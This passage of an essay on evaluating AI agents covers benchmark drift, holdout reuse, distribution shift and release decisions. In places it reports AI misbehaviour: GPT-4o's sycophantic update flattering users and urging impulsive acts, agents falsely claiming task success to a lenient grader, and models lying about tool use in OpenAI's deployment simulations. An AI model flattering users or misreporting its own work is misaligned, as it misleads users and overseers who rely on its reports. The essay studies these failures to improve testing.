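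They also had GPT-4 write calls to the APIs, and only 44.4% of 16,464 calls succeeded. Many of the failures don't show that a service had changed. Errors in how the test processed its own copy of the documentation caused 4,247 of them, and without those calls the success rate is 60%. Another 2,426 were connection problems, including timeouts and rate limits, which may have been temporary. The clearest signs of lasting change are the 1,174 calls (7% of the total) that failed because the API seemed to be gone or to expect different inputs, though some of these calls may just have been badly written.

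The grader, a version of GPT-3.5, was unreliable too. Across three runs of the same GPT-3.5 agent, the pass rate ranged from 46.5% to 55%, so a small drop could be noise, but ToolLLaMA's 23-point drop is much larger than that variation. When the team disabled working tools, scores fell considerably, so broken tools are a plausible cause of at least part of ToolLLaMA's drop.

Their replacement, StableToolBench, puts a server between the agent and the APIs. The server first looks for a stored response to the same call. If it finds none, it tries the real API, and if that fails, GPT-4 generates a response based on the documentation and up to five real examples. The server saves the result for later runs. The team also kept only the 765 of 1,100 tasks that at least two of three language models judged solvable, and replaced the grader with GPT-4. Disabling half of the working tools changed no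 agent's score by more than two points.

The scores stay stable during an outage because the agent receives simulated or stored responses instead of live ones. A simulated weather service only has to return a plausible temperature, and a stored response stays the same even after the real service changes or closes. This is acceptable for comparing two models' skill with tools, and *ParaTool* (2026) still uses the test for this purpose, but it would be a poor way to find out whether an agent works with today's services.

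### Websites that change

Tests on live websites avoid frozen responses, but their tasks can go out of date. For *WebVoyager*, He, Yao and colleagues (2024) wrote 643 tasks on 15 live sites, because a useful web agent has to cope with pop-ups, advertisements and constant updates. They could list all the acceptable answers for only 22.3% of the tasks, and expected even those answers to be stable only in the short term.

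Developers of later agents reported success rates of nearly 90% on WebVoyager. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, then tested six agents on Online-Mind2Web, a new set of 300 tasks on 136 live sites, and had people grade the results. OpenAI's Operator came first with 61%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 with 56%. The other four scored about 30%.

Changed websites don't explain this drop, because Xue and colleagues filtered out invalid tasks before testing the agents. When they examined 650 tasks from Mind2Web, the 2023 test on which theirs is based, they found that 47% were no longer valid or had out-of-date recorded steps. Expired tasks also can't explain the high scores on WebVoyager, since an expired task would normally make an agent fail.

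Easy tasks and lenient grading are better explanations for the drop. A simple program that searched Google and opened a result solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. On Online-Mind2Web's easiest tasks, which take a person at most five steps, Claude scored 90% and Operator 83%. WebVoyager's automatic grader also read each agent's final message and often accepted false claims of success. It agreed with human graders in 74% or 79% of cases, depending on the model behind it. The best version of Online-Mind2Web's grader that used a general-purpose model agreed with them in 86%. Online-Mind2Web also instructed agents not to use Google Search. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributed to the drop is unknown.

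Less evidence exists on how much expired tasks lower an agent's score. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* audited 150 failures and attributed 4.7% to broken tasks and 10.7% to graders that rejected valid solutions.

A live test also needs constant repair. The update log for the *Online-Mind2Web* dataset lists 46 tasks changed between November 2025 and January 2026, or 15% of the set. Some had expired, and others were on sites that blocked agents. Three of the six tasks updated in April 2025 needed another update by November. The maintainers try to keep each replacement on the same website and about as long as the original.

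These repairs make scores from different dates harder to compare. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, from March 2026, reports 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web, 31 points above Operator's result. Even if Operator had failed all 46 of the tasks that were replaced and would have passed every replacement, it would have scored only about 77%, so the replacements can't account for the whole increase. But the sites behind the other tasks may also have changed, and the two results may have used different grading.

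The software around the model also affects scores. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists a best score of 42.3% on the same test, from GPT-5 in a basic web agent, although GPT-5 is newer than Operator. To limit such differences, OSU NLP Group's *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard* ranks human-graded and automatically graded results separately and requires agents to start from the named website.

### Choosing between a live and a simulated environment

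Let $S(f,e)$ be the score of agent version $f$ in environment $e$. If a team tests version 1 today and version 2 in six months on live sites, the change in score is

$$S(f_2,e_2)-S(f_1,e_1)=\big[S(f_2,e_2)-S(f_1,e_2)\big]+\big[S(f_1,e_2)-S(f_1,e_1)\big]$$

The first bracket is the difference between the versions in the new environment, and the second is the effect of the changed environment on version 1. The team can separate them by rerunning version 1 on the same day as version 2, if version 1 and the model it used are still available. Guo and colleagues' rerun of ToolBench measured the second bracket, apart from noise in the grading.

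In a simulated environment, the second bracket is zero by design. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) notes that most tests of tool use have relied on simulated APIs because real ones are unstable, and τ-bench is one of those built with artificial tools. But in a simulation, the team can't see when a real change breaks its agent. After a change like the payment provider's new mandatory field, the shop's simulator would still accept the old refund form, and the agent would keep passing every refund case while real customers got no money.

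The shop therefore needs both kinds of test. It can compare versions in the simulator, where changes to someone else's website can't affect the score. It can also run a few refunds each day through the payment provider's own test system, if there is one, and treat a sudden failure as a reason to update the simulator.

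## Why does drift give no warning when overfitting can?

A team can detect overfitting by running its agent on a second set of cases from the same source as the first. Drift doesn't show up in any test built from the old data, because such a test doesn't depend on what users ask today. To detect drift, the team has to look at live traffic or at the effects on users.

### How a holdout exposes overfitting

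Developers can tune an agent on some cases and keep others hidden from everyone. A real improvement should then raise the scores on both groups by about the same amount, while a change that suits only the tuning cases raises only the score on those.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues ran this check on harnesses in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026). A harness is the software around a model, including its instructions, tools and memory. In some recent methods, an AI agent reads the logs of earlier attempts and rewrites the harness over several rounds. Wang and colleagues tuned harnesses this way on some tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and then tried them on other tasks from the same test. The gains carried over only to a limited extent.

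Part of a gain can still be real. The harness in *HarnessCompass* (2026), developed with GPT-5.4, raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 8.0 points on the tasks used for tuning and by 3.4 points on held-out tasks. The published averages imply that only about a tenth of the tasks were used for tuning, so chance may explain part of the difference between the two gains.

A holdout can also expose overfitting in a competition. Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, shows teams their score on one part of the test data and uses another part for the final ranking. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest with physics data in which one team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its score on the public leaderboard. The team came first there but eighth in the final ranking.

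### How repeated use wears out a holdout

A holdout gives a fair estimate of an agent's performance only while the agent is independent of it. The agent is no longer independent once developers use holdout scores to decide what to keep or try next.

Picking the best of many versions is enough to inflate its score. Suppose a team tries 100 versions that all have a true pass rate of 80%, and their scores on 200 cases vary independently by chance. The best version will score about 87% on those cases, but only about 80% on new ones. If the team had fixed all the versions in advance, it could correct for this, because with $k$ versions and $n$ cases, the probability that any score differs from its true pass rate by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$.

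This correction no longer works when later versions depend on earlier scores, because developers can learn a little about the hidden answers from each score. For example, someone could submit 400 sheets of random answers to a test of 1,000 yes/no questions and keep the 200 or so that score above 50%. A new sheet that gives the majority answer from those sheets to each question would score about 64%. On new questions, the same method would be right only half the time.

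Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed limiting how much each use of the holdout set reveals. Their method, Thresholdout, lets developers work freely with a training set but query the holdout only through a program. The program compares a version's average results on the two sets. If the results are close, it confirms only that; otherwise, it returns the holdout result with random noise added.

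Short answers protect the holdout because they limit the number of possible histories. If the developers have received $b$ bits of information so far, there are at most $2^b$ possible histories and so at most $2^b$ possible next steps. If each of those steps, fixed in advance, would give a misleading result with probability at most $\beta$, then the step the developers actually take gives one with probability at most $2^b\beta$. Ten bits can multiply the risk by 1,024, but a large holdout can make $\beta$ small enough to keep the overall risk low.

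*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) applied a similar idea to leaderboards. Its leaderboard publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. If developers submit $k$ versions and the test has $n$ examples, the Ladder's worst-case error grows with $(\log k/n)^{1/3}$, while the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow with $\sqrt{k}$. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises the Ladder's error bound by about a quarter, while $\sqrt{k}$ grows tenfold.

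In an even simpler version, developers learn only whether they have beaten their best result so far. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tried this in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* with AI agents that develop machine-learning models. On all eight datasets, these agents did about as well as agents that saw full scores, or slightly better.

However, the guarantees require far more cases than most golden datasets have. With 5,000 cases, 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, the basic formula of Bertran and colleagues gives a margin of error of 2.4 points for the first accepted version and 4.7 for the seventh. With 200 cases, the margins are 12 and 23 points. At best, a sharper formula can roughly halve these margins.

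### How much overfitting does reuse cause?

Reuse often does much less harm in practice than the theory allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle normally splits the test data at random, so a difference in distribution can't explain a gap between the two scores, as it could in the rebuilt ImageNet test.

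"A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning" found little overfitting in Kaggle competitions. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap between public and private test scores was within 2 percentage points of zero and about equally likely to be positive or negative, as expected by chance. Even among the top 10% of submissions, the effects were typically below 1 point. One competition received more than 35,000 submissions without a large effect.

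Five competitions had larger gaps, but Roelofs and colleagues do not count them as overfitting. One had a non-random split, one had data from only seven people, and the other three had very small test sets. The researchers tentatively recommend at least 10,000 test examples and suggest that differences in distribution may be a more pressing problem than test set reuse.

The effects may be small because successful strategies are simple. Bertran and colleagues had one agent develop a model using validation scores and then summarise its strategy in at most 32 tokens, or roughly two dozen words. In 38 of 41 cases, a second agent with only the summary and the training data came within 5% of the first agent's result or beat it. A summary that short has little room for details about particular validation examples.

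The result was different when agents could read the validation examples. Bertran and colleagues told these agents to maximise the validation score at all costs, and also made overfitting easier in several tasks by using smaller validation sets or adding wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result, in relative terms.

Teams that build agents are more exposed to overfitting than Kaggle contestants because their golden datasets often have only tens or hundreds of cases, and they read the cases their agent fails in full. They might then add an instruction that fixes one customer's unusual refund and helps nobody else. Hiding the cases reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) reports that by 2024 the organisers of the ARC Prize, an AI reasoning competition,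 had acknowledged a risk of overfitting after about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks.

Reusing a test can also lead to accepting many useless changes, even when the final score is nearly correct. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly modify a program that classifies forest types. In each of 200 rounds, the simplest method tested up to eight changes on the same 2,000 examples and kept the best one if it beat the current version. The final score overstated the true improvement of 7 points by only 0.43 points, but nearly 20% of the accepted changes brought no gain on 50,000 separate examples.

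Sun and colleagues' method reveals to the model only which change was accepted, if any, and requires stronger evidence as the search goes on. The method accepted no useless changes in 30 runs and reached the same true improvement. Its guarantee assumes that the evaluation examples come from the distribution on which the team wants the program to do well. Thresholdout and the Ladder make the same assumption, so none of these methods protects against drift.

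### Two worlds with the same test results

An agent's score on a golden dataset depends on the agent, the frozen requests and answers, and the grader, but not on the distribution of live traffic, $P_t$.

When the online shop's developers run their agent on the January test cases in July, the passes, failures and logs will be the same whether customers still ask what they asked in January or a third of them now want help with their new phones. Any alarm calculated from those results must therefore go off in both cases or in neither.

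An agent's behaviour varies from run to run, but this doesn't change the argument, because the probabilities are the same in both worlds:

$$\Pr(\text{alarm}\mid\text{drift})=\Pr(\text{alarm}\mid\text{no drift})$$

An alarm that gives a false warning 5% of the time will also detect real drift only 5% of the time. More trials or a more sophisticated statistic can't raise that detection rate.

A holdout from the same old data can't reveal drift either. Say the developers collected 1,000 cases in January, tuned the agent on 800 and kept 200 hidden. If the agent scores 90% on both groups in July, it probably hasn't overfitted by much. But both groups come from January's customers, so the developers would see the same two scores whether or not their customers had changed since then.

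The argument assumes that everything in the test is frozen. A test that uses live websites can reveal environment drift, because those websites are current. The argument also assumes that the agent is the same in both worlds. If developers have rewritten it in response to new complaints, a lower score on old cases might hint that customers' needs have changed, but the developers would already know that from the complaints.

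Something similar happens when a harness moves from one benchmark to another. *TransHarness* (Xia, Wang et al., 2026) used an existing method, Meta-Harness, to tune a harness on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The score on those tasks rose, but the score on DeepSWE fell from 73.2% to 69.0%. On DeepSWE, the new harness gained 12.7 points on tasks the old one had failed but lost 16.8 on tasks the old one had solved. Some of this may be overfitting to the 100 tasks. However, Self-Harness, which was designed to check changes on held-out tasks from the same benchmark, gained only 0.3 points on DeepSWE. The two benchmarks differ in their sources as well as their dates, so the result illustrates mismatch rather than drift. In either case, a holdout from the first benchmark can't represent the second.

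### How large can the hidden gap be?

Suppose the shop's test covers four types of request, and the shop then starts to sell phones. The table gives each type's share of the test and of later live traffic, and the pass rates of two agents (all figures are percentages):

| Type of request | Share of test | Share of live traffic | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 50 | 25 | 96 | 92 |
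| Returns | 30 | 20 | 92 | 90 |
| Product questions | 15 | 20 | 80 | 82 |
| Device set-up | 5 | 35 | 50 | 70 |
| **Overall, test** | | | **90.1** | **88.8** |
| **Overall, live traffic** | | | **75.9** | **81.9** |

Agent A leads by 1.3 points on the test but trails by 6 points on live traffic. Neither agent has become worse at any type of request. Agent A loses more because it is weak at device set-up, which counts for only a twentieth of the test but more than a third of live traffic. The developers would have seen the same test scores if the mix of live requests had still matched the test.

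The distance between the two mixes limits how large the gap can be. Let $p_k$ be the share of type $k$ in the test, $q_k$ its share of live traffic and $a_k$ agent A's pass rate on it. With $D$ as the distance used earlier for ChatGPT's topics,

$$\sum_k p_k a_k-\sum_k q_k a_k=\sum_k(p_k-q_k)\,a_k\;\le\;D\,(a_{\max}-a_{\min})$$

Here $D$ is 0.35, because order status and returns together lose 35 points of share and the other two types gain them. The gap would be largest if all of that share moved from the agent's best type to its worst. Agent A's pass rates range from 50% to 96%, a spread of 0.46, so the gap can be at most $0.35\times0.46=0.161$, or 16.1 points.

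Agent A's actual gap is 14.2 points, close to the limit. The share that moved came from types where agent A averages 94.9% and went to types where it averages 54.3%. Agent B's pass rates vary less across types, so its limit is 7.7 points and its actual gap is 6.9.

A shift of the same distance can also make a test score too low. If 35% of traffic had moved to order status instead, leaving 85% order status and 15% returns, agent A would pass 95.4% of live requests, 5.3 points more than on the test. So the developers need to know which requests have become more common as well as how far the mix has moved.

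The topics of ChatGPT requests shifted by 21.6 points in a little over two years. A shift of that size would cause a gap of at most 10 points for an agent with the same spread as agent A. But this limit holds only if the pass rate within each type of request stays the same. If customers start to ask harder questions about returns, or the correct answers change, the gap can exceed it. The test also gives no pass rate for types of request it doesn't contain.

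### What extra data can reveal

| Extra data | Reveals overfitting? | Reveals input drift? | Reveals current accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More runs of the old test | No | No | No |
| An unused holdout from the old data | Yes | No | No |
| Live requests without correct answers | No | Yes | Only with further assumptions |
| Live requests with correct answers | Only together with a holdout | Yes | Yes |

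Developers often have plenty of unlabelled data, meaning live requests with no correct answers attached. If the shop's developers sorted a few hundred of these requests by type, they would easily notice that device set-up had risen from 5% to 35%, though smaller shifts require statistical tests. They could then multiply each agent's old pass rate on each type by that type's new share and add the results to estimate live pass rates of 75.9% and 81.9%, without labelling any live requests.

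This estimate is correct only if the pass rate for each type of request hasn't changed. Suppose the shop has also shortened its return window, and agent A's pass rate on returns has fallen from 92% to 60%. Its live pass rate is then 69.5%, but the requests look the same as before, so the estimate stays at 75.9%. Even without such a change, the estimate can be imprecise. In a test of 200 cases, only 10 would concern device set-up. If agent A passed five of them, its true pass rate on set-up could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%, and that uncertainty alone could move the live estimate by about 11 points either way.

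*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that such assumptions are necessary. Even someone who knows the full distribution of old requests and answers, and the full distribution of new requests, can't work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new requests unless they assume enough about the change to determine which answers are now correct.

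They illustrate this with two common assumptions that can fit the same data but give different accuracies. For example, suppose the shop's agent sorts complaints about dead phones into defects and flat batteries. It calls a complaint a defect whenever the customer writes "won't turn on", a phrase found in 90% of complaints about defects and 40% of those about flat batteries. In the test, half the complaints are about defects, so 65% contain the phrase and the agent is right 75% of the time. Later, 80% of live complaints contain it. There are two possible explanations:

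- Customers may be using the phrase more often, while complaints with and without it are as likely to be about defects as before. The agent's accuracy is then about 73%.
- A faulty batch may have raised the share of defects to 80%, while customers describe each problem as they always did. The accuracy is then 84%.

The unlabelled complaints can't show which explanation is right, but checking some of the phones could.

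The problem is even worse for new kinds of request. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives an example in which the old and new inputs do not overlap, and no one can tell from the observed data whether a system has the lowest possible error on the new inputs or the highest. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses its own version of the two worlds to prove that if the old data contains no examples from some region, no method that learns only from that data can guarantee low error there.

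Methods that make assumptions can still be useful. Garg and colleagues estimate accuracy from a model's confidence in its answers. They set a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases above it equals the model's accuracy on those cases. The share of new cases above the same threshold is then their estimate of the model's accuracy on the new cases. In their experiments, mostly on images, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. But their proof implies that the method must fail for some kinds of change.

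Other signals that can be computed without correct answers can also be misleading. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8% over a 100-turn conversation. Meanwhile, a measure of reply stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98 because the replies became more alike as they got worse. A team that watched only for falling stability would have missed the failure.

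Labelling live requests avoids these assumptions. If the shop's developers checked agent A's answers to 200 randomly chosen live requests, they would find a pass rate of about 76%, give or take 6 points, which is clearly below the 90% on the test. The sample would also show the new mix of requests and any outdated answers. The developers would still need a holdout from the old data to find out how much of the gap came from overfitting.

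Labelling requests takes expert time, and developers would have to repeat it as traffic changes. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes applications where privacy rules prevent developers from even reading the queries and responses, so nobody knows how well the test set still matches real use.

### When overfitting is silent and drift is not

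Overfitting can be just as hard to see as drift when a benchmark has no clean holdout, and many agent benchmarks have none. Wang and colleagues criticise earlier work on automatic harness tuning for reporting final scores on the same benchmarks that had guided the tuning. A high score on those tasks could come from a better harness or from one that merely suits the tasks, and readers can't tell which from the score alone. In the extreme case, an agent given a table with the answer to every test case would score 100% without any skill.

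But a team that suspects overfitting can still build a retro-holdout or search the agent for traces of it. The agent's instructions may mention details from particular test cases, or the model may recite the answers, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified. Drift leaves no such traces because the change happens outside the agent.

Drift can, however, produce signals outside the test. If the shop receives 10,000 requests a week, the change in the mix raises agent A's weekly failures from 990 to 2,410. Even if only one in ten failures leads to a complaint, support staff would see complaints rise from about 100 a week to 240, and the share about device set-up would rise from 25% to 73%.

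Business measures can help in the same way. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) lists customer satisfaction and conversion, the share of visitors who buy something, among the indicators of a group of failures that includes input drift. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running some of the same automatic checks, such as whether a reply has the required format, on both test cases and live replies, and investigating when the results diverge.

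These signals are harder to interpret than a test score. Complaints may rise because parcels arrive late, and sales may fall because a competitor has cut its prices. Some failures lead to complaints only much later, or never. A customer who gets wrong advice about a SIM card may blame the phone, and if the agent wrongly promises a refund, the customer will be satisfied until the shop refuses to pay. A sudden rise in complaints is a good reason to label a sample of live requests, but a steady number doesn't show that the old test still matches what customers need.

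## Which development decisions go wrong when the test set is unrepresentative?

Developers who rely on an unrepresentative test set may release the worse of two versions, overlook harm from a change, stop work too early or spend months on the wrong problem. The two best-documented mistakes, by OpenAI in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026, both came from gaps in the tests, and neither shows that a test had gone out of date.

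### Which version to release

To choose between two versions of an agent, a team only needs the test to measure the difference between their scores accurately. But the test can rank them in the wrong order, as it did with the shop's two agents, when they differ most on requests that are underrepresented in the test.

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, argues that a team can only learn from its own past releases whether its test is good enough to base release decisions on. The team needs to check whether gains on the test went along with gains for users across earlier changes. If the link is strong, the team can release a change after a large enough gain on the test and drop it after a large enough loss. Changes with results in between need an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version. In one worked example, test results explain 60% of the variation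 in the effect on users, and the team accepts a 10% risk that a released change brings no benefit. Even then, the team can release only 14% of changes and drop 6% on the test result alone, while the other 80% still need an A/B test.

Schultzberg tried the method on 183 headline experiments from the website Upworthy. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how many people clicked. Both measurements were fairly precise, but the ratings explained only about 2% of the variation in clicks, so the rule required a trial for every headline. Clear headlines need not attract more clicks, so the result shows that a test can measure the wrong quality precisely, but it isn't an argument against testing in general.

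OpenAI made a more serious mistake of this kind on April 24 and 25, 2025, when it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Results from the offline tests, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy.

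The company went with the positive results over the testers' unease. By Sunday, April 27, it could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

One likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. The A/B test relied partly on the same ratings, so flattery could improve results in both training and the test.

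Old test requests can't be the main explanation, because the A/B test used current ones and missed the sycophancy too. OpenAI lacked a measure of sycophancy. Its account does contain one hint of drift, since people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more often than a year earlier, and flattery can do more damage there. But OpenAI doesn't show that adding such requests to its tests would have changed the decision to release the update. If graders had scored the replies only for how much users liked them, the update might still have passed. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and says that concerns about behaviour can now block a launch even when the metrics are good.

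A later OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, offers firmer evidence on the choice of test requests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had the unreleased model write a new one. They counted how often the model misbehaved in the new replies, for example by lying about tool use, and compared this with the rate after release. They also looked at OpenAI's existing test of "challenging prompts", real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The recent conversations correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases, while the challenging prompts did so in 7, about as many as expected by chance.

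A golden dataset made of past failures resembles the challenging prompts, so it may also be a poor guide to whether the next version will fail more often in ordinary use. But there were only thirteen cases, and for GPT-5.4, forecasts from the recent conversations were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. They did better mainly where rates changed a lot.

Teams that choose a model for a coding agent face the same problem with public benchmarks. Jain reports in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that Haiku, a small Anthropic model, sometimes matches or beats GPT-5 on these benchmarks. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, therefore built its own test from its engineers' real sessions, and says the resulting ranking is closer to what developers experience. This is a vendor's account of its own test, but it fits the results on SWE-bench,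 where realistic requests also changed the order of some models.

### Whether a change did harm

A team that runs its tests after every change can see harm only in situations that the tests contain. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes:

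| Released | What Anthropic did | What went wrong | Undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, to shorten long waits | Users found the agent less intelligent | April 7 |
| March 26 | Cleared old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour | A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the agent became forgetful and repetitive | April 10 |
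| April 16 | Told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100 | The quality of the code fell | April 20 |

Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, general decline.

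The tests did not fail in the same way each time. For the first change, they arguably worked, because they had shown that medium effort made the agent slightly less intelligent and much faster. Anthropic thought this was a good tradeoff, but users disagreed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that the internal evaluations caught none of the three problems, which is too harsh about the first.

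The second change was harder to test because the bug appeared only after an hour's break. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and employees' daily use. Two unrelated internal experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

The third change is the clearest case of a test set that was too narrow. Anthropic tested the new instruction for several weeks, saw no regressions and released it with a new model, Claude Opus 4.7. During the investigation, its engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the agent's instructions to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

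This is evidence of missing coverage, but not of drift. Anthropic doesn't report any change in what users asked for, and the broader evaluations would probably have shown the same drop before the release. Part of the problem was a mismatch from the start, because many employees were using a different build from the public one. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the agent's instructions, release risky changes gradually and have more employees use the public build.

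Logs from real sessions did contain signs of a problem. InfoQ describes an outside audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, in which Stella Laurenzo found that the agent had begun to edit code sooner, after less research and reasoning. The postmortem does not confirm every claim in the audit, but the symptoms fit the three causes.

A poor test set can also lead a team to reject a good change. The outdated answers about returns could have done this at the shop.

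### When to stop improving

Many teams stop working on a problem when the score reaches a target or stops rising. If the shop's developers had aimed for 90%, they would have stopped with agent A, which scored 90.1% on the test but passed only 75.9% of live requests. With a test set made of old failures, they might instead keep working too long, improving replies to rare requests months after ordinary customers were satisfied.

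Anthropic points out in its guide to evaluations that a test with scores near 100% can still reveal regressions but can't show improvement. The guide's example is Qodo, a code review startup that was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5. Qodo's tests gave the model coding problems to solve in one go, but most of the gains were on longer, more complex work. A company in this position could easily decide not to switch to a better model. Qodo built a new set of tests in which the model works as an agent, and the progress became much clearer. The account doesn't mention whether Qodo's customers had started to ask for longer tasks, so this too is a gap in coverage, not necessarily drift.

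Cursor's test comes closer to showing drift. Jain says the company replaces tasks every few months to follow changes in how developers use agents, and that by version 3 the typical task involved about twice as much code and twice as many files as in the first version. According to Cursor's changelog, version 3.0 covered editing, restructuring and fixing code. Later versions added planning, code review and advanced tool use, and version 4.0 introduced long tasks such as investigations and managing jobs. The best model on version 4.1 scores 65.4%, leaving plenty of room for improvement.

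A team that had kept only the editing and bug-fixing tasks could have concluded its agent was nearly finished. But Cursor also made the test harder on purpose, so the growth in task size does not measure how much developers' requests have changed.

### Where to put effort

Developers usually work on what they expect to raise the test score most. Raising the pass rate on request type $k$ by $\Delta_k$ raises the test score by $p_k\Delta_k$ but the live pass rate by $q_k\Delta_k$, where $p_k$ and $q_k$ are again the type's shares of the test and of live traffic.

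Order status makes up 50% of the cases in the shop's test but 25% of live traffic, while device set-up makes up 5% of the test but 35% of live traffic. Suppose the developers can either raise agent A's pass rate on order status from 96% to 98% or raise its pass rate on device set-up from 50% to 70%. Either change would add 1 point to the test score. On live traffic, the first would add half a point and the second would add 7 points. If the first takes less time, the developers will probably choose it and miss most of the possible gain.

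Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, looked for this kind of imbalance across the field by comparing 43 agent benchmarks (72,342 tasks), including SWE-bench and WebVoyager, with the US labour market. They sampled tasks from the larger benchmarks in small batches until new batches added few new kinds of work, which left 10,288 tasks in all. GPT-5 then matched each task to fields of work and skills from the occupational database O*NET. People who checked a sample agreed with about 90% of the matches.

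Computing and mathematics, mostly programming, was by far the most common field, although it accounts for only 7.6% of US employment. Management made up 1.4% of the 19,179 mapped examples and legal work 0.3%. The researchers classified 88% of management tasks and 70% of legal tasks as digital, so agents may be able to do this work too. The researchers suggest that benchmark makers prefer programming because its tasks are easy to describe and its results easy to check.

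But employment shares don't measure demand for agents. A team that builds a coding agent is right to test it on code, even if few people work as programmers. Employment can be a bad guide even for a general assistant. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026, almost five times the share of US jobs in those fields. Usage is also a biased measure. Managers may not give agents much of the work that agents do badly, and agents may do it badly because few developers test it. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that better programming skills can help with work in other fields.

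The percentages describe the variety of benchmarks better than their total volume, because the team sampled only 300 tasks from one benchmark with 16,833. The comparison also covers a single point in time, so it shows mismatch but not drift.

### When an old test still ranks versions correctly

An old test may overstate performance and still identify the better version. Image models kept their rankings when researchers rebuilt the tests, and some evidence suggests that language models do too.

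*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) compares test results with customer satisfaction for eleven versions of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries at the bank Nubank. The team built the tests from the bank's own support conversations. The two versions that improved most on the tests had failure rates 20 to 25 points lower than the first version's, and they also had the largest gains in satisfaction, about 37 points. A version that had barely improved on the tests brought almost no gain in satisfaction.

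This is good evidence that a representative test can guide releases, but not that an old one can. The team also used the tests to exclude unpromising versions before they reached many customers, so it could not find out whether any of the excluded versions were good. The size of the effect also differed between products. For Nubank's debt agent, failures fell by only 3.5 points while satisfaction rose by 40 points.

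Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026), in *Still Fresh?*, tested the effect of time more directly. They had 14 search models look for documents that answer 203 questions about LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications, once in files from October 2024 and once in files from October 2025. LangChain's own collection shrank by two thirds in that year, but related projects had taken over much of the material, and the ranking of the models barely changed. Of the 91 pairs of models, one changed order on one measure of accuracy, and up to 14 did on another. The researchers kept the questions the same and had a language model judge again which documents were relevant. The result therefore supports reusing old questions with updated relevance judgments, but it does not test input drift.

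A simple condition shows when changes in the mix of requests can't reverse a ranking. Let $d_k$ be version A's pass rate on type $k$ minus version B's, and let $L=\sum_k p_k d_k$ be A's lead on the test. With $D$ as the distance between the old and new mixes, A's live lead is

$$\sum_k q_k d_k = L-\sum_k (p_k-q_k)\,d_k\;\ge\; L-D\,(d_{\max}-d_{\min})$$

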